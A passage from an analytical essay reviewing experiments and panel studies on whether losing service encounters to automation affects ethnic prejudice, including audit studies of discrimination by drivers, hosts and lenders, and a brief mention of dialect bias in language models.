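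Lowe offers several explanations. People may feel less anxious with a stranger on a screen. Online participants may pay closer attention to the task and the questions that follow. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is easier when the whole experiment is a conversation followed by a questionnaire. Some evidence supports this last explanation. Contact had effects almost 0.1σ smaller on outcomes that involved real money or observed behaviour than on ordinary survey answers, though the difference was clear only in the clean comparisons. Part of the gap may also come from politics, since six of the seven experiments brought together supporters of opposing parties, although the seventh, on religion in India, also found strong effects.

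Even if online contact is more effective, replacing call-centre and chat agents may not do more harm than replacing cashiers. Participants in the online cross-party experiments knew that they were talking to someone from the other side, but customers in a chat window seldom know this. A phone call with an agent who has a recognizable accent is a closer match, but none of Lowe's seven experiments covers anything like it.

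### From arranged contact to a checkout

Half of the interventions in Lowe's review involved at most an hour of contact, and some were doorstep conversations of only a few minutes. The imagined shopper described earlier meets a cashier from another ethnic group about 1.7 times a week. At two minutes per encounter, the shopper accumulates an hour of contact in about 18 weeks. But that hour is spread over about 30 separate encounters, whereas half of the interventions had each participant meet just one outgroup member.

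Neither review gives much reason to think that longer contact works better. Clochard finds an average effect of 0.27σ for a single meeting and 0.25σ for more than ten meetings. Lowe finds no relationship between hours of contact and effect size. Both reviews compare studies that differ in many other ways, and the longest contact took place in settings such as barracks and classrooms, where participants had little choice about it. Still, the brevity of a purchase is not enough reason to dismiss it as a form of contact, and what people do in that time may matter more.

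Almost all of the experiments were designed to make contact go well. Researchers chose popular activities, recruited supportive organizations and kept the groups on an equal footing. Mousa limited Muslims to about a quarter of each team so that the Christian players would feel at ease. Supermarket queues aren't designed to reduce prejudice, and some customers meet a cashier who is having a bad day. So 0.1σ is probably too optimistic for a single encounter.

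The experiments may also underestimate the effect of years of service encounters, because they add some contact and measure its effect after days or months. A shopper meets hundreds of workers over a decade, and no researcher has randomly assigned contact with that many people. But much of the shopper's contact may be redundant, since someone who already has colleagues and neighbours from other groups probably learns less from another friendly cashier than a displaced Iraqi Christian learned from a Muslim teammate.

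Lowe's clean estimate of 0.08σ compares contact with the outgroup with contact with one's own group. The bundled comparison, between people who had contact and people who did nothing, is closer to what happens when a self-checkout machine replaces a cashier. The bundled average is larger, at 0.13σ, but it includes the effects of job training, lectures and two-week camps, which cashiers don't provide.

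Automation also removes encounters with members of one's own group, which may increase prejudice. In northern Nigeria, according to Lowe, Christian and Muslim men who attended a 16-week vocational course with only members of their own religion discriminated more afterwards than men who attended no course. The researchers suspected that classmates had bonded and become more generous mainly to their own group. If shopping had the same effect, customers served only by their own group might become less prejudiced when a machine replaced the staff. However, across the five experiments that allow the comparison, the average effect of own-group contact was 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

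## What field experiments on brief encounters show

Customers almost never join a team with the people who serve them, so experiments in football leagues and barracks are only a loose guide to service encounters. In a few closer experiments, researchers have sent strangers to wait on railway platforms, had rival shopkeepers do a jigsaw together, and compared patients who happened to see doctors from different ethnic groups. Attitudes improved in some of these encounters and got worse in others, and the length of the encounter doesn't explain the difference.

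### Sharing a place without dealing with each other

In 2014 the political scientist Ryan Enos published an experiment on commuters in mostly white suburbs of Boston, where on average 4.4 percent of residents were Hispanic. Green's *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters* describes the design. At each of nine stations, Enos picked two rush-hour trains that ran close together and chose one at random. Pairs of native Spanish speakers then waited on the platform before that train for ten working days. They didn't know the experiment's purpose, and Enos gave them no instructions about talking to other passengers. Commuters on both trains had already answered three questions: whether immigration should rise or fall, whether illegal immigrants without criminal records should be allowed to stay, and whether English should be the national language. A random half answered again after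 three days and the rest after ten.

Commuters who shared a platform with the Spanish speakers gave more restrictive answers to all three questions. The effects on the first two were large and statistically significant. The effect on the third, about making English the national language, was smaller, but most people already supported that. The effects were stronger among commuters who waited on the platform than in the whole sample, which included people who waited in their cars. This suggests seeing or hearing the pairs was the cause. After ten days the effects were weaker, though still in the same direction, and Enos thought people were growing used to the newcomers. Commuters did not become more conservative in general.

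Nobody in the experiment had to deal with the Spanish speakers, so it tested exposure and not the interaction between groups that Green concludes governments should encourage. It also depends on only 18 trains, and the weakening between the third and the tenth day could be chance. Still, it is a problem for half of Agar's argument, because his San Francisco engineer only glimpses the store clerk, and in Boston a glimpse of an outgroup made people less generous towards it. But Enos brought Spanish speakers to places that had few, whereas most shoppers have seen cashiers from immigrant families for years, so any reaction to novelty would have faded long ago.

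Exposure also did harm in Kabul, this time to behaviour. In *Imagined vs. Actual "Others"*, Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi (2016) invited day labourers who spoke Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, to give some of their earnings to a hospital. They randomly assigned the men to three groups. One group was asked to give to a hospital in a Dari-speaking province. The other two were asked to give to a hospital in a province of the Pashtuns, who speak Pashto, and waited their turn either among other Dari speakers or with Pashtuns in the room. The men gave about equally to the two hospitals when no Pashtuns were there, but having Pashtuns in the room cut donations by 25 percent.

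The longer the men waited together, the less they gave. Condra and Linardi (2019) report in the published version, *Casual Contact and Ethnic Bias*, that this decline occurred among labourers who did not speak the other group's language. The organizers had offered no guidance on how to interact and no reason to cooperate. Condra and Linardi think that in such a setting the men mostly noticed the differences between the groups. However, the researchers could not assign language skills at random, and a Dari speaker who has learned Pashto may already have Pashtun friends or customers.

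The room in Kabul is more like the queue at a benefits office than the counter. Someone who waits an hour among strangers whose language they don't understand gets plenty of exposure to them but no contact. If automation removed the queue, relations between groups might not suffer at all, at least in a country with Afghanistan's recent history.

Repeatedly seeing the same strangers may have a different effect. In *The (Spatial) Ties that Bind*, Bollen accepts that in most research, increased casual contact with an outgroup deepens divisions, but argues that this research has neglected repeated contact with the same people. In her survey experiment in Accra, Ghana, repeated casual contact made people more willing to help members of other ethnic groups, because it changed what they expected in return and what they thought might happen if they behaved badly. A customer who will see the same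 cashier next week has a similar reason to behave well. A ride-hailing passenger will probably never see the driver again, but the rating system that Agar describes gives the passenger another reason to. However, a survey experiment can't show that years of nodding to the same shopkeeper have this effect.

### A few minutes of shared work

In Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, local shopkeepers resented Chinese migrants who had opened competing shops and could buy goods more cheaply through their own networks. *Improving intergroup relations through actual and imagined contact* (Gu, Mueller and colleagues, 2017) reports a July 2014 experiment with 60 Malawian shopkeepers and 60 Chinese migrants, nearly all of them shopkeepers too. Each Malawian sat beside a Chinese partner, and the two exchanged name cards. In the control group, each person then solved a jigsaw alone and in silence. In the other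 group, each pair had up to an hour to solve two jigsaws together. Because participants in both groups sat next to a stranger from the other side, the experiment separates the effect of working together from that of sitting close.

The Malawians and Chinese migrants who did puzzles together hardly spoke, because they had no common language. They passed each other pieces and pointed to where they might fit. Even so, the Malawians said they would enjoy spending spare time with Chinese migrants more than the control group did, at 4.37 on a five-point scale against 3.83. Their general attitude towards the Chinese didn't change. The Chinese participants' attitude towards Malawians was 0.77 points better than in the control group, but the rise in their interest in spending time with Malawians was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Most of the gains remained when the researchers telephoned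 ten days later.

Gu and colleagues attribute the result for Malawians to self-interest. A Malawian trader has much to gain from a Chinese contact who knows cheaper suppliers, and the jigsaw showed that getting along was easier than expected. A Chinese trader gains less from a Malawian contact. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the attitudes of the Chinese improved. In a separate experiment with 60 other Malawian shopkeepers, half imagined climbing a mountain with a Chinese shopkeeper and half with a Malawian one. Those who imagined a Chinese companion were no keener to spend time with Chinese migrants than those who imagined a Malawian.

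The Malawian experiment had only 30 people from each nationality in each condition, a sample chosen to detect an effect of 0.74σ, which is several times what the best reviews now lead us to expect. The researchers assigned whole sessions to one condition or the other, and the first three were all control sessions, so anything that changed over the three days could have affected the comparison. In an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Intergroup Relations through Actual and Imagined Contact*, Gu, Mueller and colleagues (2016) contrast their design with Enos's, in which the Spanish speakers talked to each other rather than to the commuters. They regard the commuters' hostile response as a reason to insist that contact be cooperative and pleasant.

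*Contact and the Price of Prejudice* (Andersen, Clochard and colleagues, 2026) measured prejudice in money and tested whether a short joint task reduces it. In the experiment, 164 Japanese students at the University of Osaka stuffed envelopes alone for 12 minutes, then with a partner for another 12. The partner was Japanese for 108 of them and an international student, usually from China or India, for the other 56. Each student then made 30 choices between possible partners for a later paid session, seeing each candidate's name and how many envelopes the candidate had filled. In 23 of the choices, one candidate was Japanese and the other foreign.

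The researchers fitted a curve to these choices:

Pr(foreign) = Λ(α + βΔ)

Students chose the foreign candidate over the Japanese one with probability Λ(α + βΔ), where Δ is how many more envelopes the foreign candidate fills and Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Among students who had worked with a Japanese partner, α was −0.358 and β was 0.150, so they picked an equally fast foreigner Λ(−0.358) = 41 percent of the time. They were indifferent when the foreigner was 0.358/0.150 = 2.4 envelopes faster. Candidates averaged 40 envelopes, so these students gave up about 6 percent of earnings to avoid a foreign partner. Students who had worked with a foreigner were indifferent at 1.8 envelopes, or 24 percent less.

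That drop is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 2.9 envelopes, more than the whole price, to a rise of 1.9. For a difference of this size to be statistically significant, the study would have needed roughly 18 times as many students, or nearly 3,000. So the experiment leaves open whether 12 minutes of cooperation helps. Andersen and colleagues also report that partners talked mostly in the first minute, when they introduced themselves and agreed how to proceed, and at the end, which is about as much talk as a purchase involves.

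Language may have mattered in Osaka too. The university's Chinese students must meet language requirements for admission and speak nearly fluent Japanese, while its Indian students mostly do not. Contact seemed to help more when the partner spoke good Japanese, but the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers could not separate the effect of language from that of nationality.

### A doctor's appointment and a knock at the door

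The closest evidence to a randomized experiment on service encounters comes from medical clinics in Israel. *Diversity in Health Care Institutions Reduces Israeli Patients' Prejudice Toward Arabs* (Chagai Weiss, 2021) compared Jewish patients whom the clinics had assigned more or less haphazardly to a Jewish or an Arab doctor. Those who saw an Arab doctor were about one sixth of a standard deviation less inclined to exclude Arabs, and slightly more optimistic about peace. The effect of this single short visit on exclusion was a little larger than the average effect of much longer contact programmes.

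This result could encourage Agar, because patients do not come to the clinic to meet Arabs and the encounter is brief. But a doctor has more authority than the patient, so the visit contradicts stereotypes that a low-paid job might confirm. The doctor resembles the well-dressed restaurant customer whom Myrdal treated as an exception. The visit also involves a private problem, a good deal of talk and a shared aim, all of which are missing at a shop till. The clinic result therefore should not be used to estimate the effect of encounters with cashiers.

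*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2020) reports three preregistered experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States. In the first experiment, which was about unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers only gave arguments for including immigrants, while others also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with the voter. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations that included the stories reduced exclusionary attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

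Voters do not choose the canvasser who comes to their door, much as passengers do not choose their driver, but the canvassers had training and a script designed to bring out personal stories. Broockman and Kalla's earlier Miami experiment on attitudes to transgender people worked about as well when the canvasser was not transgender. The benefit therefore seems to come from the conversation rather than from meeting a member of the outgroup. This helps to explain why Tanaka's Muslim students could have polite conversations in a Dutch village about a shortage of rural students without improving anyone's view of Muslims.

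### Talk, language and a common task

| Setting | Talk between the groups | Common language | Joint task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston platforms | None required | Not used | No | More hostile |
| Kabul waiting room | No guidance given | Some had one | No | Less generous |
| Lilongwe jigsaws | Almost none | No | Yes | Partly better |
| Osaka envelopes | A minute or so | Often | Yes | Unclear |
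| Israeli clinics | Yes | Yes | In a sense | Better |
| Doorsteps, arguments only | Yes | Yes | No | No change |
| Doorsteps, with stories | Yes | Yes | No | Better |

Relations got worse where people merely shared a place. No single feature explains the other results. Relations improved between the Malawian pairs even though they had no common language, so a joint task can apparently substitute for conversation. The doorstep conversations involved no joint task, and they improved attitudes only when the talk became personal.

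The settings also differ in country, outgroup and outcome, so comparing rows is weak evidence. Features that researchers varied within one experiment are a safer guide. Gu and colleagues tested the joint task this way, and Kalla and Broockman tested personal stories. Both features helped, although Gu and colleagues' experiment was small. None of these experiments assigned a common language at random, so its importance remains a reasonable guess.

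A typical checkout involves a common language, a few words of talk and a task that barely needs two people. That places it somewhere between the Boston platform and the Osaka laboratory, where the evidence for any benefit is weakest. A benefit is more likely from a half-hour taxi ride with a talkative driver, or from the small vegetable shop that the South Korean interviewee counted as contact because the staff asked how she was. If this is right, self-checkout first removed the encounters that mattered least, those in quick and silent purchases. Counting lost encounters, as in the imagined shopper's week, then overstates the loss at tills relative to the loss in taxis.

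### What people do when they can choose

An experiment in Milan gives good support to Agar's claim that people stick with their own kind when they have a choice. For *Prosociality Beyond In-Group Boundaries* (2024), Baldassarri, Gereke and Schaub recruited 558 Italians from 55 ethnically mixed neighbourhoods, representative of the city's population in age, sex, education and employment. The participants played games for money on a tablet with partners described in short profiles, such as a 52-year-old woman born in Morocco who worked in elderly care.

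In the first game, each player divided €10 with a partner who could do nothing in return. Italians gave about €3.70 on average, whether the partner was Italian or an immigrant. More than half gave both the same amount. The rest split about evenly between those who favoured Italians and those who favoured immigrants, largely in line with their politics.

The second game tested trust. The player could send part of €10 to a partner, the researchers tripled it, and the partner decided how much to send back. Half of the Italian players were assigned a partner, and they sent immigrants as much money as they sent Italians. The other half chose between two partners, and they were about 8 percentage points less likely to pick an immigrant than an Italian. In a third game, the partner had to solve a logic puzzle. Players preferred a teacher to someone who likes watching television, but they preferred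 an Italian teacher to an immigrant teacher by about 12 percentage points.

The games measure how Italians treat immigrants, but not whether dealing with immigrants changes anyone's mind. The partners also appeared only as text on a screen, and the Kabul labourers discriminated only when members of the other group were in the room. Italians may therefore treat immigrants less equally in person than in the games. In *Everyday discrimination in public spaces*, Zhang, Gereke and Baldassarri (2022) had Italian, Nigerian and Chinese assistants each sit on a platform bench in the Milan metro, and recorded whether passengers sat down beside them. Commuters avoided the seat next to a Nigerian, but not next to a Chinese person. Business clothes, which suggest a good job, did little to reduce this avoidance.

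Baldassarri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Agar's. They argue that buying, selling and working push people to deal with strangers they would never have chosen, and that this makes them more willing to cooperate beyond their own circle. They cite research in which people from societies that rely more on market exchange treat strangers more fairly, but those societies differ in many other ways. The theory also doesn't settle whether people need to see the stranger, so it is unclear whether buying from a robot-run warehouse, which still depends on hundreds of unknown workers, has the same effect as handing money to one of them.

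In the Osaka experiment, students were also less likely to avoid a foreigner who worked faster. When the candidates were equally fast, students in the control group chose the foreigner 41 percent of the time. If the foreigner filled ten more envelopes than the other candidate, the same curve predicts 76 percent (Λ(−0.358 + 1.5)). Most people who would rather avoid an outgroup will deal with its members if doing so is faster or pays better.

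This mechanism has long operated in service work, where a customer with a mild preference for a native-born driver takes whichever car arrives first. But an AI service may be as quick and as cheap as a person, so customers could avoid the worker without waiting longer or paying more. The first to switch would probably be those who already had the least goodwill. In Milan, Italians with immigrant friends were more willing to pick immigrant partners and treated them better, which suggests that people who already have contact keep choosing it. Average figures for lost encounters would then understate the loss among the people Agar most wants to reach, although their encounters may also have gone worst.

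### How staff treat minority customers

The evidence so far concerns what customers think of workers or strangers, but customers from minorities also have to put up with how workers treat them. An *audit experiment* measures that treatment by sending out pairs of testers, or pairs of written requests, that differ only in the group the tester or writer seems to belong to.

Ride-hailing is the service where AI is now replacing people most directly, and its drivers have discriminated against Black passengers. *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2016) reports on nearly 1,500 rides that testers ordered in Seattle and Boston. In Seattle, Black passengers waited up to 35 percent longer. In Boston, Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers using African American-sounding names. The rides are about a decade old and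 the companies have since changed their apps, so the gap may be different now.

Field experiments have also found discrimination by hosts, salespeople and bus drivers. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) sent requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities. Hosts accepted guests with distinctively African American names about 16 percent less often than otherwise identical guests with white names. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) ran more than 300 paired visits to car dealers. Dealers quoted white men lower prices than Black or female testers who followed the same script. Zhang and colleagues also cite an Australian experiment by Mujcic and Frijters, in which testers asked to ride buses without a valid fare. Drivers agreed 72 percent of the time for white testers and 36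 percent of the time for Black testers.

In each of these cases the worker had to decide whether to cancel, accept, bargain or do a favour. This fits the Milan result that people discriminate mostly when they have a choice to make. A supermarket cashier scans fixed prices for whoever is next and so has less room to discriminate, although a guard or self-checkout attendant still decides whom to watch.

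Discrimination also reduces contact between groups. A driver who cancels on a Black passenger prevents an encounter, as a robotaxi does, and leaves the passenger waiting. Zhang and colleagues cite research linking small slights accumulated over a lifetime to chronic stress and worse health. Passengers who have often been treated this way may simply be better off in a car with no driver, and they might think better of the majority if they had fewer drivers to resent.

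### Whether machines discriminate less

Some evidence suggests that taking a person out of the transaction narrows racial gaps in what people pay. Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso (2003), in *Consumer Information and Discrimination*, found that Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2 percent more than others for new cars at dealerships, but nearly the same price as white buyers when they used an online referral service. People who shop online may be better bargainers anyway, so the service may not explain the whole difference. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied American mortgages, where they could separate the price of credit risk from any extra charge, and found that lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more interest for the same risk. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that algorithmic lenders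 did this about 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders.

The other 60 percent of the gap remains even with no loan officer to cause it. A pricing program with no data on race can still charge minority borrowers more if they have fewer lenders nearby and the program charges more to people who are unlikely to shop around.

People can still be biased when they make decisions online. Baldassarri and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 recruiters on a Swiss job platform, in which candidates from immigrant backgrounds faced a penalty of 4 to 19 percent depending on their country of origin. Airbnb hosts also discriminated. With robotaxis, no driver sees the passenger's name before accepting the trip, but a company still decides which neighbourhoods its cars serve.

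Automated service can also fail some groups more often. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since, so those error rates are out of date, but a caller whom a bot misunderstands more often gets worse service, which ordinary complaints about rudeness would not capture.

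AI can show racial bias even when a human agent would have few cues to a customer's race. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models the same content written in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, though nobody had mentioned race. A company's chatbot could show the same bias toward customers. The experiment tested hypothetical judgments about jobs and court cases, so it does not measure how often customers get worse service from a bot. Companies could find out by running the same kind of audit that researchers ran on drivers and hosts. A bot is easier to test because an auditor can send it thousands of matched requests in an afternoon.

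## What happens when the same person's contact rises or falls

The experiments described so far gave people contact they would not otherwise have had, but automation takes away contact they already have. *Panel studies*, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, or *waves*, record falls in contact as well as rises. Psychologists recently applied a stricter method to these studies and found almost no sign that people's attitudes follow changes in their own contact. The clearest exception is close contact after a sudden change of surroundings, such as a move to a foreign university.

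### Separating change from stable differences

Agar's argument requires a person's prejudice to rise when their own contact falls. A survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish this change from self-selection.

The *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, which Hamaker and two colleagues proposed in 2015, separates such change from stable differences between people. It splits every score into three parts:

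Cₜ = Mₜ + K + cₜ

Pₜ = Nₜ + L + pₜ

C is a person's contact and P their prejudice in wave t. M and N are the averages of everyone in that wave. K and L are the distances at which this person usually stands above or below those averages. What remains, c and p, is the person's deviation from their own usual level in that wave. The model then links the deviations across waves:

pₜ = a × pₜ₋₁ + b × cₜ₋₁ + error

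The key coefficient is b. If it is negative, people become less prejudiced than usual after a period of unusually high contact, and more prejudiced after unusually low contact. A matching equation for c lets prejudice affect later contact.

Suppose people average five conversations with immigrants this month. Anna usually has two more than the average, but this month she has only four, so her deviation is 4 − 5 − 2 = −3. If b were −0.5 on a 100-point prejudice scale, and her prejudice were at its usual level this month, the model would predict prejudice 1.5 points above her usual level next month.

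Most earlier panel studies used a plain cross-lagged model, which predicts prejudice from the previous wave's contact and prejudice without K and L. That model can show an effect of contact on prejudice where none exists. A single prejudice score is only a rough guide to someone's usual level, because people answer a little differently each time. People with little prejudice tend to have more contact, so a person's contact score adds information about that usual level and helps predict later prejudice.

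The stricter model has two limits that matter for automation. The averages M and N include any change that affects everyone at once, so if every supermarket in a country removed its cashiers in the same year, b would not reflect any harm that followed. The model also uses one b for rises and falls, so it assumes that losing contact has an equal and opposite effect to gaining it.

### From seven years to a single day

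Sengupta, Reimer and colleagues (2023), in *Does Intergroup Contact Foster Solidarity With the Disadvantaged?*, used yearly surveys of more than 22,600 New Zealanders of European descent from 2011 to 2017. They measured how many hours people had spent with Māori friends in the past week and, in the first five waves, how often they had good interactions with Māori. The political outcomes were support for Māori protest marches, for cultural policies such as teaching the Māori language in primary schools, and for policies that redistribute resources, such as reserving places for Māori to study medicine.

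People with more contact over the whole period gave more support, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.47. But people who had more contact than usual in one year did not give more support than usual the next year. For good interactions, one extra point on the seven-point contact scale went with 0.006 to 0.008 points more support on the seven-point outcome scales, and none of these estimates differed detectably from zero. The highest value in any uncertainty range was 0.028, and even then a three-point fall in contact would reduce support by less than a tenth of a point.

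Changes in people's contact with Māori friends did not shift their support for policies that would help Māori. This result is directly relevant to Agar's San Francisco engineer, who is supposed to vote differently because he has seen the clerk, which is far less contact than a friendship involves.

Hodson and Meleady (2023) looked at feelings towards foreigners, which might be easier to change than political views. In *Replicating and Extending Sengupta et al. (in press)*, they surveyed 946 White British adults in October 2020 and as many of them as they could again in April and July 2021. Participants reported how many hours they had spent face to face with foreigners in the past week, how warmly they felt towards foreigners, and whether they agreed with statements such as that foreigners had gained more economically than they deserved. People with more contact overall were again less prejudiced,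 with correlations of −0.17 and −0.21 for the two measures, but changes in a person's contact did not predict later changes in either. According to Hodson and Meleady, an earlier analysis of the New Zealand survey by Barlow and colleagues found only a few weak effects of contact on later warmth or anger.

*The between-person and within-person effects of intergroup contact on outgroup attitudes* (Friehs, Bracegirdle and colleagues) found the same pattern among British schoolchildren and German adults.

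Researchers disagree about why people with more contact are less prejudiced if changes in contact have no visible effect. Hodson and Meleady point to two stable outlooks, a preference for hierarchy between groups, and a readiness to defer to authority and punish those who break with tradition. Once they took these into account, the link between a person's usual contact and usual prejudice was no longer statistically significant. But for feelings towards foreigners, the correlation shrank only from −0.21 to −0.17, so the two outlooks explain little of it. Friehs, Bracegirdle and their colleagues found that ideology, personality and demographic characteristics did not account for the link.

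The stable link may also result from contact in the years before the first survey. If so, people who lost contact might become more prejudiced too slowly for any of these studies to detect.

The effect could also come and go between surveys. A study that compared a month's food intake with blood sugar a month later would miss the effect of every meal. Shulman, Meleady and colleagues give this example in *Fluctuations in Prejudice Do Not Track Fluctuations in Ordinary Contact* (2024) to explain why they ran three studies with shorter gaps. Each surveyed about 1,000 White British people five times, at intervals of a day, a week or a month depending on the study. Participants reported how many interactions they had had with people from ethnic minorities and rated their feelings towards them from 0 to 100.

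Shulman and colleagues found no detectable effect of contact on prejudice at the next survey in any of their 12 estimates. When they separated good interactions from bad ones, one of 24 estimates was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The weekly study gives a rough upper limit on how much prejudice would rise in the imagined shopper who loses about two outgroup encounters a week. The largest reduction in prejudice within any of its uncertainty ranges is about 0.6 points per interaction. At that rate, two fewer encounters would raise prejudice by about 1.3 points the following week, or 0.05σ if σ is 25 points. The best estimates are much closer to zero, and three of the four have the opposite sign. But this calculation covers only one week of fewer encounters, and the shopper's loss would continue for years.

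### Twenty-one published studies under three models

In *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (2026), Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues tested whether the findings of the older panel studies would hold up under stricter methods. They obtained 31 datasets from 21 publications, covering 33,348 participants. All the studies tracked naturally occurring contact over at least three waves. The team analysed each dataset with the plain cross-lagged model, a version that also controls for contact and attitudes in all earlier waves, and the random-intercept model.

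The table gives average results on a scale close to that of a correlation. Positive numbers mean that more contact went with more favourable attitudes, and brackets show the uncertainty ranges.

| Model | Positive or neutral contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-lagged | 0.054 (0.032 to 0.075) | −0.060 (−0.102 to −0.017) |
| With all earlier waves | 0.019 (−0.026 to 0.065) | −0.041 (−0.083 to 0.001) |
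| Random-intercept, change within persons | 0.008 (−0.006 to 0.021) | −0.028 (−0.067 to 0.010) |
| Random-intercept, differences between persons | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.41) | −0.33 (−0.62 to −0.04) |

Only the plain model gives a clear effect of contact on later attitudes, and stable differences between people are enough to explain it. On average, these differences made up about 35 percent of the variance in contact and 37 percent of the variance in attitudes, and the two stable parts correlated at about 0.3. Even if contact had no effect, contact in any wave would therefore correlate with attitudes in any wave at about 0.3 × √(0.35 × 0.37) = 0.11. The plain model's estimate was 0.054. With no real effect, it would still give about 0.07 if people's deviations from their usual attitude disappeared by the next wave, and about 0.055 if a fifth of each deviation carried over.

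There could still be real effects in some settings. Across 207 tests of within-person change, 27 were significant in the direction that contact theory predicts and 6 in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about five in each direction, so 27 is well above chance, although the tests are not independent of one another. The effects varied a great deal between datasets, but Friehs and colleagues had too few to work out why. They also calculate that only about a quarter of the data came from samples large enough to detect effects of the usual size, although combining the studies makes up for much of this.

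Twelve of the 21 publications measured friendships with outgroup members, and none specifically measured service encounters. If changes in the number of outgroup friends barely predict changes in attitudes, changes in the number of outgroup cashiers a person meets are unlikely to predict them any better.

### Whether ordinary contact varies too little

Meleady, Shulman and colleagues defend contact theory in *Contact Ruptures*. They argue that most panel studies follow people whose homes, jobs and friends stay the same, so their contact hardly changes and little happens to shift their attitudes.

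The reanalysis counts against the simplest version of this defence, because people's contact scores changed a good deal from wave to wave. On average, about 65 percent of the variance in contact was within persons. Some of that is measurement error, since someone may answer "often" one year and "sometimes" the next though nothing in their life has changed, and the random-intercept model treats such errors as real deviations. But even if half of the within-person variance in both contact and attitudes were error, the true effect would be about twice the estimate, or 0.016 instead of 0.008, which is still tiny.

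A better version of the defence is that lasting changes in contact may affect prejudice differently from brief ones. Somebody who meets more immigrants than usual in March may be back to normal in April, whereas moving from a village to a city changes the company they keep for years. Shulman and colleagues suggest that contact might affect prejudice through short-term fluctuations, rare major events, or experience that accumulates slowly. They compare slow accumulation to strength training, where a single session has no visible effect but years of sessions do. Their studies tested only short-term fluctuations.

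One panel study with a random-intercept model did find a within-person effect. Górska and Tausch surveyed Polish adults after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when more than a million Ukrainians had entered Poland. Shulman and colleagues report that people who gained Ukrainian friends became more supportive of collective action for Ukrainians two weeks later. An increase in overall contact had no such effect, so the event alone was not enough to produce it.

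### Students in new surroundings

Meleady and colleagues define a contact rupture as a sudden change in a person's environment that disrupts their social networks and substantially raises or lowers their contact with an outgroup. They studied two such changes, surveying students four times in each study. The first study followed 429 British students through their first year at two British universities and asked about international students. The second followed 373 students who left or came to Britain for a year abroad and asked about people from the host country. The first survey asked about the months before the move.

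Contact rose after both moves and stayed high. The average on the scale for hours of contact went from 3.5 to 8.2 among the first-year students and from 4.5 to 14.4 among those who went abroad. Attitudes did not improve on average. First-year students' ratings of international students fell about two points from 84 on a 100-point scale. The year-abroad students rated their hosts about two points higher, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

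Some students changed much more than others, and those whose close contact grew most also tended to warm most to the outgroup. The published figures imply a correlation between the two changes of about 0.8 in the first study and 0.7 in the second. For casual contact, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.04. More good contact was associated with warmer attitudes, and more bad contact with colder ones.

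The second study is more relevant to service encounters, because casual contact with people from the host country presumably included many shop assistants, waiters and bus drivers. Casual contact rose by 2.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 points for close contact, so too little variation cannot explain the lack of a link with attitudes. The estimates for casual contact are imprecise, though. In the second study, the uncertainty range for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, so a modest benefit remains possible.

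The result for close contact does not prove that contact changed anyone's attitude. Students who had begun to like their hosts would have made more friends among them, and the model does not show which came first. Students also chose to go abroad, the study had no comparison group outside the programme, and participants reported their earlier contact from memory after the new term had started. Some models produced impossible values, such as a correlation above 1 between changes in positive contact and attitudes, although simpler versions gave similar conclusions.

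### Whether automation is a rupture or a slow drift

Paolini, Dixon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a habit-rupture model of intergroup contact in everyday settings*, try to explain both sets of findings. They argue that people can often choose whom they deal with in everyday life, and that some of the contact they do have is unpleasant. Both keep groups apart and lead people to settle into *contact habits*, with stable levels of contact and stable attitudes. Ordinary variation doesn't disturb these habits, but a rupture in someone's life or in society can break them and allow new ones to form.

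On this model, the effect of automation depends on how abruptly it changes a person's contact. Self-checkout has spread across the United States over decades, but a single shopper may experience it as a sudden change, because the local supermarket can replace most of its tills over a weekend. That change is still small compared with a year abroad. The imagined shopper loses between 2 and 16 percent of all contact with other groups and keeps the same friends, colleagues and neighbours. Replacing ride-hailing drivers with robotaxis changes even less for most passengers.

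Displaced workers come much closer to a rupture than customers do. A cashier who loses the job also loses hundreds of encounters a week with the public, along with colleagues who may come from other groups. If the cashier moves to a less mixed workplace or doesn't find another job, the loss could last for years and include close contact, the kind that mattered among the students. The evidence on ruptures therefore suggests that automation is more likely to change workers' attitudes than customers'.

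Some customers may also lose more than the average figures suggest. Shulman and colleagues cite a proposal that the effects of contact level off with experience, so early encounters with an unfamiliar group matter most. If so, a retired person in a segregated suburb who meets other groups only in shops could lose most of the benefit when a staffed till closes. This is an inference from the proposal, and nobody has tested it on people who lost their last regular contact with other groups.

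A gradual loss of contact could still matter through its effect on children. Hodson and Meleady cite research in which the link between contact and prejudice weakened during adolescence, and suggest that contact may change people mostly in childhood. If so, children who grow up with home delivery and driverless taxis would form their habits without the encounters their parents had, and a study that followed the parents would miss the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare people born at different times, but those people also differ in schooling, media use and the diversity of their surroundings.

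### Lost contact in the COVID-19 lockdowns

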